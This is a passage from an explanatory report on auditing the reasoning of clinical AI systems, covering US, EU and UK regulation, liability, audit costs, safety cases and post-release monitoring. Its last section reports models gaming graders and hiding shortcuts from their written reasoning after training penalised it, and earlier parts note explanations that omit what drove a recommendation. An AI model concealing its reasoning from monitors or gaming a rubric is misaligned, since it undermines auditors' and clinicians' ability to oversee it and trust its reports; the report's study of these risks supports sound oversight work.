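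Better explanations might help, but a treating clinician would still lack much of what an auditor has. The clinician sees only one version of one case, so can't tell whether the advice would have changed without the scan order in the record. Nor can the clinician see a shortcut that shows up only as a pattern across 300 patients. The OpenEvidence figures on questions outside a clinician's own field suggest that clinicians also tend to ask for help where they know least. Some systems may not have a treating clinician at the point of decision. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing.

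Clinicians see the patient, so they can catch errors in the record that no auditor working from that record could discover. For example, a doctor who has just examined someone's leg knows that the "swollen right calf" in the record is actually the left. Clinicians are therefore a good source of reports about individual errors, but a poor final check against systematic ones.

### What US law asks for

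US law nevertheless relies heavily on the treating clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. Its text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out four criteria that the software must meet:

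1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

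The fourth criterion is the closest US law comes to a test of reasoning. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended users and patients, listing the inputs and explaining how to obtain them, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. That description should cover the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also give facts about the individual patient and flag what is missing or unexpected in the record. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to that patient, for example how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline.

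In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor to consider. Although the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, it fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't see which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. By contrast, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it shows how the patient's details match the guideline and which expected data were missing.

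These requests are sensible, but they are about disclosure. Under this criterion, the FDA doesn't ask developers for a count of reasoning errors or for evidence that the stated basis produced the recommendation. For example, the model that diagnosed a lung clot from the scan order cited the patient's surgery, pulse and calf in its explanation. That explanation would be contrary to the guidance, because the FDA wants developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation. But a doctor reading it would find a good basis to review, and nothing on the FDA's list would reveal that the scan order had been left out. Only usability testing, which the FDA thinks some developers may need, involves watching what clinicians do with the explanation, and the tests needn't include faulty advice.

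The exemption also creates an odd incentive, because software that explains itself well enough to meet all four criteria is exempt from the FDA's device oversight. A fluent explanation can therefore help a product avoid outside review, even though experiments with planted hints have shown how much such explanations can leave out.

The FDA recognizes part of this problem. It defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions and considers it worse when a decision is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion. The headache assistant advises emergency doctors about possible brain bleeds, so it would almost certainly be a device. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe a great deal of healthcare, which leaves developers unsure whether their software is affected. But the clinicians in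 Jabbour's and Qazi's studies were misled without any emergency, so having time to review a recommendation doesn't guarantee a good review.

The January 2026 revision, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls incremental, gives developers more room in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software could, for example, offer one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But a model may wrongly treat the alternatives as highly improbable, as the case of the patient with a normal but late CT scan illustrates.

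The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. The FDA's decision will not apply to AI that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

### What the EU and the UK require

The EU's AI Act has broader duties. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs outside review under EU device law, which also makes it "high-risk" under the Act. The Act then requires the following:

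- **Transparency:** the system must be clear enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.
- **Logging:** the six-month minimum for keeping the system's automatic logs binds hospitals as well as providers, for any logs under their control.
- **Human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider has to design for this, and the hospital has to assign people with the training and authority to do it.

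The logging duty would be the most useful to an auditor. But logs that record only when the system ran and who used it might satisfy the law without helping an auditor replay an agent's investigation, so a hospital should require in its contract that the logs include every retrieval and calculation.

The oversight duty includes enabling staff to stay aware of automation bias. In Qazi's trial, a 20-hour course on AI did not prevent this bias, so awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

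The start date for these duties is unsettled. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would allow a delay until 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. An auditor who needs logs or explanations before August 2027 will have to get them by contract.

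EU medical device makers already pay private companies called notified bodies to assess their products, and the AI Act builds on that system. Notified bodies can ask for technical documents and further tests, so they could examine an AI system's reasoning. But the Act doesn't set out a method for doing so, and few notified bodies are likely to have enough clinicians to grade hundreds of reasoning traces.

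The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's data as a medical device. But the device rules in Great Britain predate modern AI, and a lot of software falls into the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The MHRA runs a scheme called AI Airlock to try out difficult products under supervision, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, co-wrote the 2022 framework for medical algorithmic audits.

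English health service standards already require both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. The standards predate language models and do not require anyone to test their reasoning. The results of such a test would still fit naturally in a safety case, which a named clinician would have to sign.

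### Who pays when the reasoning was wrong

Liability affects who has a reason to commission an audit. If only the doctor is liable for a mistake, the developer has less incentive to look for flaws in the model's reasoning.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum* that says doctors are now in a "no-win" position, because they are expected to rely on opaque tools and also to answer fully for the outcome. Bettelheim cites an Alabama lawsuit over a death, which involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

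In autumn 2026 the American Medical Association published an issue brief that would spread responsibility more widely by giving physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties. It does so on the grounds that much of how AI is built and deployed is outside a physician's control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also criticises indemnification clauses. These contract terms make one party cover another's losses, so a vendor can use them to pass the cost of its own product's errors to the hospital.

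In November, Bettelheim reports, the association went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and it wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harm from tools they force physicians to use. In one of its examples, an AI product makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way of checking this.

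The association represents physicians and has an obvious interest in moving liability elsewhere, but the experiments support its position on this point. Trained doctors miss faulty reasoning so often that making them solely responsible for catching it is hard to justify.

Patients also have trouble proving fault. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard quoted by Medical Brief, says that they may be unable to find out how a product works or show that it caused the harm, while the companies and hospitals blame each other. An action log and a dated audit would help with both problems. They would also help a patient's lawyer show that a developer knew about a flaw, which gives a cautious developer a reason not to look for one. Compulsory insurance might counter that, because an insurer that has to pay claims would want to see an audit before setting a price.

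### A division of labour

Since the candidates have different strengths, it makes sense to split the work. For the headache assistant, the evidence would support something like this:

1. **An independent laboratory designs and runs the main audit.** It gathers cases from several hospitals, because no single department sees enough brain bleeds. It employs the clinicians who write the key and grade the reasoning, and it keeps the cases secret so that developers can't train on them.
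2. **The developer and the model provider supply access.** The laboratory's clinicians read the full traces on the provider's own computers and leave with marks, not copies. The provider also tells the laboratory whenever it changes the model.
3. **Each hospital runs a smaller local check.** It tests the assistant on its own recent patients, compares a sample of records with the original scans and reports, and keeps the action logs.
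4. **Treating clinicians and patients report problems.** The hospital passes their reports to the laboratory, which turns recurring ones into new test cases.
5. **Accreditors confirm that the hospital does its part.** They can check that the local tests took place and that someone read the error reports, which suits their experience of inspecting management.
6. **The regulator makes access compulsory and acts on serious findings.** Nobody else on the list can force a reluctant provider to cooperate or protect patients at every hospital at once.

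Academic groups would be most useful outside this routine, developing new methods and re-examining the laboratory's work, including its marking key. Without that check, one mistaken rule in the key could affect every hospital that relies on the audit.

The AMA considers clinicians best placed to decide whether an AI tool is valid for a particular use. Clinicians are necessary, but they often disagree about individual steps in the AI's reasoning and can't see a shortcut that doesn't appear in the text, so they need to work with engineers who can alter the cases.

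### Cost, secrecy and other objections

Grading the 475 confirmed bleeds would take about 160 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost about $24,000 for one set of cases and one version of the model, excluding the cost of collecting the cases and writing the key. If 500 hospitals each did this, grading alone would cost about $12 million.

Sharing the work makes the audits far cheaper. If the laboratory grades the 475 cases once and each of the 500 hospitals grades 60 of its own at a cost of $3,000, the total is $24,000 + (500 × $3,000), or about $1.5 million. A local sample of 60 is too small to find rare errors, but it can reveal a large change in performance. For example, the melanoma model that relied on ink would make about 4 mistakes in 60 cases at the first hospital and about 15 at the second.

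The bill returns with every update, and small developers would feel it most. AdvaMed, the trade association for US device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk, Bettelheim reports. It has a point about proportion. A program that reminds doctors about overdue blood tests doesn't need 475 graded traces. But the same argument supports thorough audits for products like the headache assistant, where one bad inference could kill someone. (Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, so each side would prefer the other to pay.)

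Who pays for an audit also affects the auditor's independence. A laboratory that developers hire directly may lose business if it fails too many products. Hospitals could pay into a common fund instead, or a regulator could assign laboratories to developers and set the fee. Either arrangement would make a laboratory's next contract depend less on giving favourable results. However, a laboratory with close ties to a few large hospital groups might still favour the systems those groups have built.

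Providers are most likely to refuse because of trade secrecy. Full traces are commercially valuable because a competitor can train its own model on them, as the Glasgow team did with traces from an open-weight model. Having graders read the traces on the provider's premises reduces that risk, but the graders will still learn something about how the model works. Regulators and financial auditors already handle confidential material under legal duties not to disclose it. The FDA expects exempt software to explain the basis for its recommendations in plain language, even if the algorithm is proprietary.

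A provider that sells a general-purpose model may reply that it doesn't make a medical device and owes a hospital nothing beyond its standard terms. Individual hospitals have little power to persuade it otherwise, but a large group of hospitals buying together might, as might a clinical software company that could switch to an open-weight model. Until a provider yields to such pressure, outside auditors will mostly have to work with altered records, visible explanations and action logs, and state in their findings that they never saw the full reasoning.

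## Using the findings to approve, restrict or reject a system

An audit gives a hospital separate results for a system's answers and its reasoning. When the hospital is choosing between two systems, the one with more accurate answers may have worse reasoning.

### Two systems that change places

Suppose a hospital tests two agents that review patients' records for kidney injury. System A gives the right verdict in 88% of cases, but 12% of its correct verdicts rest on a prohibited step, such as relying on a billing code alone. System B is right in 85% of cases, and 4% of its correct verdicts rest on a prohibited step. Their defect-free accuracy, which counts only correct verdicts reached without such a step, is:

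- **System A:** 88% × 0.88 = **77.4%**
- **System B:** 85% × 0.96 = **81.6%**

| Per 1,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no prohibited step | 774 | 816 |
| Correct, with a prohibited step | 106 | 34 |
| Wrong | 120 | 150 |

These numbers are invented, but Chatrath and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between real agents.

The better choice depends on how often the prohibited steps will keep producing right answers where the hospital plans to use the system. If that share is *s* and nothing else changes, A's accuracy will be 77.4% + (10.6% × *s*) and B's will be 81.6% + (3.4% × *s*). A will remain more accurate than B only if *s* is above about 58%.

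A may be the better buy for reviewing last year's admissions, because the billing codes are already in the records and mostly right. If the hospital wants to warn doctors about patients now on the ward, it should base its choice on the reversal, because staff usually assign the codes after discharge. A would have no code to rely on, and its accuracy could fall as low as 77.4%.

Before basing its decision on the reversal, the hospital should check whether the rule penalises a valid route to the answer and whether the reversal is due to chance. A clinician can check the first by reading a sample of the flagged verdicts. For the second, if each agent reviewed a separate set of 500 cases, the margin of error on the 4.2-point difference would be about 5 points.

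### When a combined score hides what counts

Averaging accuracy and defect-free accuracy gives nearly equal scores, 82.7% for A and 83.3% for B, although the two systems fail in different ways. Defect-free accuracy is itself a combined score, because a wrong verdict and a right verdict with a bad step count equally against a system. It also doesn't account for severity. If most of B's extra errors were missed kidney injuries and most of A's errors were false alarms, a hospital might reasonably choose A despite B's higher defect-free accuracy.

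Checklists that add up points can reward worse answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the total score changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after both changes, despite missing its most important recommendation.

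The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if every criterion in it was met. Naming an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points. A hospital that wants a single omission to decide the outcome has to say so explicitly.

Whoever approves a system can set separate minimum standards, like the pass marks for the headache audit, and compare accuracy, defect-free accuracy and price only among the systems that meet every one. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that manage patients over weeks or months, so that a good value on one safety indicator doesn't compensate for a critical deficit in another.

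### Writing a safety case

A safety case is used to show that a system is safe enough for its stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure with three parts: a claim that can be true or false, evidence made up of facts such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

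Here is a short safety case for the headache assistant, with invented results. The main claim is:

> The assistant is safe enough to advise emergency doctors at this hospital on which adults with a new headache and no head injury need investigation for a brain bleed.

Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its advice is right often enough** | It advised investigation for all 475 patients with a bleed and gave acceptable advice to 285 of 300 routine patients | The cases came from hospitals with similar patients | Local records may be less complete |
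| **Its reasoning rarely misleads** | 1 of the 475 explanations had an error that could lead a doctor to miss the bleed, and 97 of 100 altered pairs behaved as the key required | Clinicians graded every explanation against a locked key, which puts the upper bound at about 1% | They did not see the hidden reasoning |
| **Doctors use it safely** | In a simulation with some faulty advice, 40 doctors missed no more bleeds than they did without the assistant | The simulation used the same screens and time limits as the department | 40 doctors are too few to reveal a small effect |
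| **The hospital will notice if it gets worse** | The supplier must announce changes, and clinicians grade a sample every month | A large rise in errors would show in the sample | Rare errors may take years to show |

The reasoning audit supports only the claim about misleading reasoning. If clinicians had found four dangerous errors among the 475 explanations, both that claim and the main claim would have failed, even though the advice was right for every patient with a bleed.

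*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that existing safety case templates for clinical AI help to show that the AI itself is safe but don't fully cover how clinicians interact with it. The simulation is meant to cover that interaction.

A safety case can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* warns that inadequately defined evidence leads to false conclusions. "Clinicians reviewed the reasoning" would be an example, because it leaves out how many cases they read, which version of the system produced the reasoning and what counted as an error.

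### What to do after a bad finding

A failed claim doesn't always mean that the hospital must reject the system, because a narrower claim may still be true.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrower use** | The errors are concentrated in patients whom staff can identify beforehand | Exclude patients who take blood thinners |
| **Mandatory review** | A reviewer has the information and time to catch the error | A senior doctor examines every patient before discharge |
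| **Fix and re-test** | The developer knows the cause | Correct the rule about late CT scans, then test on new cases |
| **Refusal** | Dangerous errors are common, or nobody can explain or contain them | Keep the assistant out of the department |

Restricting a system to certain patients works only if staff can recognise the excluded patients without the system's help. The hip fracture program from the 2022 audit, for example, did badly on abnormal hips. To exclude them, a hospital would need someone to look at each X-ray first, which removes part of the reason for having the program.

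Mandatory review is probably the easiest restriction to announce and overrate. In the experiments with deliberately faulty advice, trained doctors often followed it. Review is likely to work better if the doctor records an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, although this takes longer.

Reviewing an agent's decisions one at a time has another weakness, which Liu and Liu illustrate with an invented patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents clots and requires regular blood tests. The patient is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. A reviewer might approve each step, but closing the task may delete the only reminder, and then nobody would make sure the test happens. Liu and Liu want a separate system to keep each such duty open, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone confirms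 it is done.

They also suggest limiting an agent's authority in stages. It might go from acting on its own to taking only certain actions, then to making recommendations, and finally to leaving the decisions to people. After a critical problem, the agent would go straight to the last stage. This gives a hospital more options than keeping an agent or switching it off, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients safer.

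A fix needs to be tested on new cases because the developer may already know the old ones, and because the problem may have a different cause than the auditors supposed. For example, cropping the markers out of the COVID-19 X-rays did not fix those models. If the auditors had checked only that the models no longer responded to markers, they might have thought the problem was solved.

### Repeating the audit after release

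Safety cases in fields like aviation usually describe a design that changes only when its engineers change it. Lee and colleagues point out that this isn't true of an AI product that depends on another company's language model, because that company may update the model outside the product owner's control. The safety case should therefore name the exact version it covers, and some or all of the audit should be repeated when the model changes.

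| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | The provider replaces the version the assistant runs on | The full audit, on cases the developer hasn't seen |
| **The prompt** | The supplier adds an instruction to keep answers short | The altered pairs and the patients with a bleed |
| **The records** | The hospital adopts a new template for scan reports | The local check, with a comparison against the original reports |
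| **The patients** | The department starts to see teenagers | A new claim and a new set of cases |

A change in clinical guidelines should trigger a review of the marking key, even if the system stays the same.

Some changes go unannounced, so the hospital also needs a regular sample. Suppose a group of ten hospitals grades 400 of the assistant's traces a month (or its visible explanations, if the provider hides the traces). At six minutes each, this takes:

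400 × 6 = 2,400 minutes = **40 hours**

At six minutes a trace, reviewing the monthly sample would take one clinician about a working week and cost $6,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. Six minutes is realistic only for one clinician with a finished key. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every trace, as in the main audit, the same sample would take 133 hours.

The group can use the error rate in the original audit to decide when a monthly result is bad enough to act on. If 2% of routine traces contained an important error, it should expect about 8 in a monthly sample of 400. If the rate had not changed, it would see 15 or more by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so 15 is a sensible trigger for an investigation. The sample would reach that trigger in about nine months out of ten if the true rate rose to 5%, but in fewer than one month in four if it rose only to 3%.

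The monthly sample is much too small to monitor missed bleeds, since only about 4 of the 400 patients would have a bleed. If each department sees 2,000 of these headaches a year, the whole group sees about 17 bleeds a month. Clinicians could grade all 17 with less than two extra hours of work, but they would still need more than two years to reach 475 bleeds.

### The STRAICS thresholds

Al-Horani and Tadesse, whose 5% limit on a fall in AUC was mentioned earlier, published a fuller set of triggers in July 2026 as part of the STRAICS (Socio-Technical Resilience Assurance for Intelligent Clinical Systems) framework.

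| Measure | What it tracks | Proposed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Population Stability Index (PSI) | Change in the mix of input data | Investigate above 0.1, retrain above 0.2 |
| AUC | How well the model ranks patients by risk | Review after a fall of more than 5% |
| Calibration slope | Whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough | Review if it is off by more than 20% |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome | Review after a rise of more than 15% |
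| Time | Age of the model | Retrain every 6 to 12 months, with data from at least 5,000 patient encounters |

A yellow alert means investigate, orange means recalibrate, and red means return to the previous version.

Al-Horani and Tadesse have not tested these thresholds. Their paper is a review that proposes a framework, and it has no data from a hospital that used the framework. They leave validation to future research and say that each institution must adjust the thresholds to its own patients and tolerance for risk. They also say that a weighted combination of the measures prevents false alarms, but they don't give the weights or any evidence for this.

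A worked example shows what the PSI can and can't detect. For each group of patients, it multiplies the change in the group's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. If patients over 65 go from 30% to 50% of the total:

0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.30) + (−0.20) × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70) = 0.10 + 0.07 = **0.17**

That calls for an investigation but not retraining. The model may handle older patients well, in which case the alert is harmless but unnecessary. More seriously, the PSI covers only what someone has chosen to measure. If a hospital tracked its patients' age and sex but not the ink around their moles, the index would stay at zero when nurses began drawing circles around every lesion.

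The AUC trigger is ambiguous, because a 5% fall from 0.80 could mean a fall to 0.76 (relative) or 0.75 (absolute). It is also too easily set off when a disease is rare. In a department with 20 bleeds among 2,000 patients in a year, the AUC of an unchanged model would drop from 0.80 to 0.76 or lower by chance in about one year out of four.

The thresholds suit risk models better than language models. A hospital can't retrain a hosted language model, and an assistant that gives advice without a probability has no calibration slope or Brier score. Al-Horani and Tadesse also argue that auditors should be able to reconstruct a system's reasoning, but they set no threshold for this. A hospital that adopted STRAICS would have to add its own, such as the 15 errors in 400 traces. The three alert levels would still be useful because they commit the hospital to a response before anything goes wrong.

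### The danger of training on audit scores

A developer whose system gets a poor reasoning score may want to use the audit's grader to train the next version. Medical models already learn from similar scores. In *FaithMed* (2026), a model judge marks each reasoning step against a rubric, and training rewards the steps that score better than alternatives in a similar situation. Training this way may improve the reasoning, but it may also teach the model to write whatever satisfies the judge.

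Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a non-clinical training run at Google in which the model's reasoning became less honest. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

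*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

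If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

An auditor who only read the traces would have counted 10% fewer shortcuts and reported an improvement.

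Related evidence from medicine concerns graded answers rather than hidden reasoning. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking its answers against checklists. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these marks early in training and 65% by the end.

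About a third of the wrong marks in the study went to answers that met only part of a criterion. Graders could make the same mistake with the headache key if it combined its two requirements into one. A lenient grader might then give full credit to an answer that recommends angiography but doesn't note that the normal scan came too late.

Using a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, helped. The three models rejected only 15% to 21% of its new marks, with no upward trend, and the trained model kept improving on a separate health benchmark. But judges who didn't see the checklists still preferred the original model's answers, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less factually correct and less relevant.

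*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a larger fall. Training a small model on added-up checklist points raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which it had not trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer. Training on grouped criteria, with added conditions that cancel a group's points, limited the fall to 36.8. (A language model did the marking, so these figures aren't clinicians' verdicts.)

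At least one developer of medical models has reported the same problem in its own work. According to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the company's earlier checklist training encouraged padded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. The company now adds criteria in response to what the model writes, so that the model can't learn a fixed list.

A developer can still act on an audit by correcting the training data, giving the model better sources, or removing a shortcut from the images. But the auditor should keep the test cases and the marks on individual traces out of training, and should ask whether the developer has rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. If so, a cleaner trace is weak evidence of better reasoning, and the auditor should rely more on action logs and altered inputs. If the model had been using a billing code, for example, the auditor should accept that it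 has stopped only if removing the code no longer changes its verdicts.
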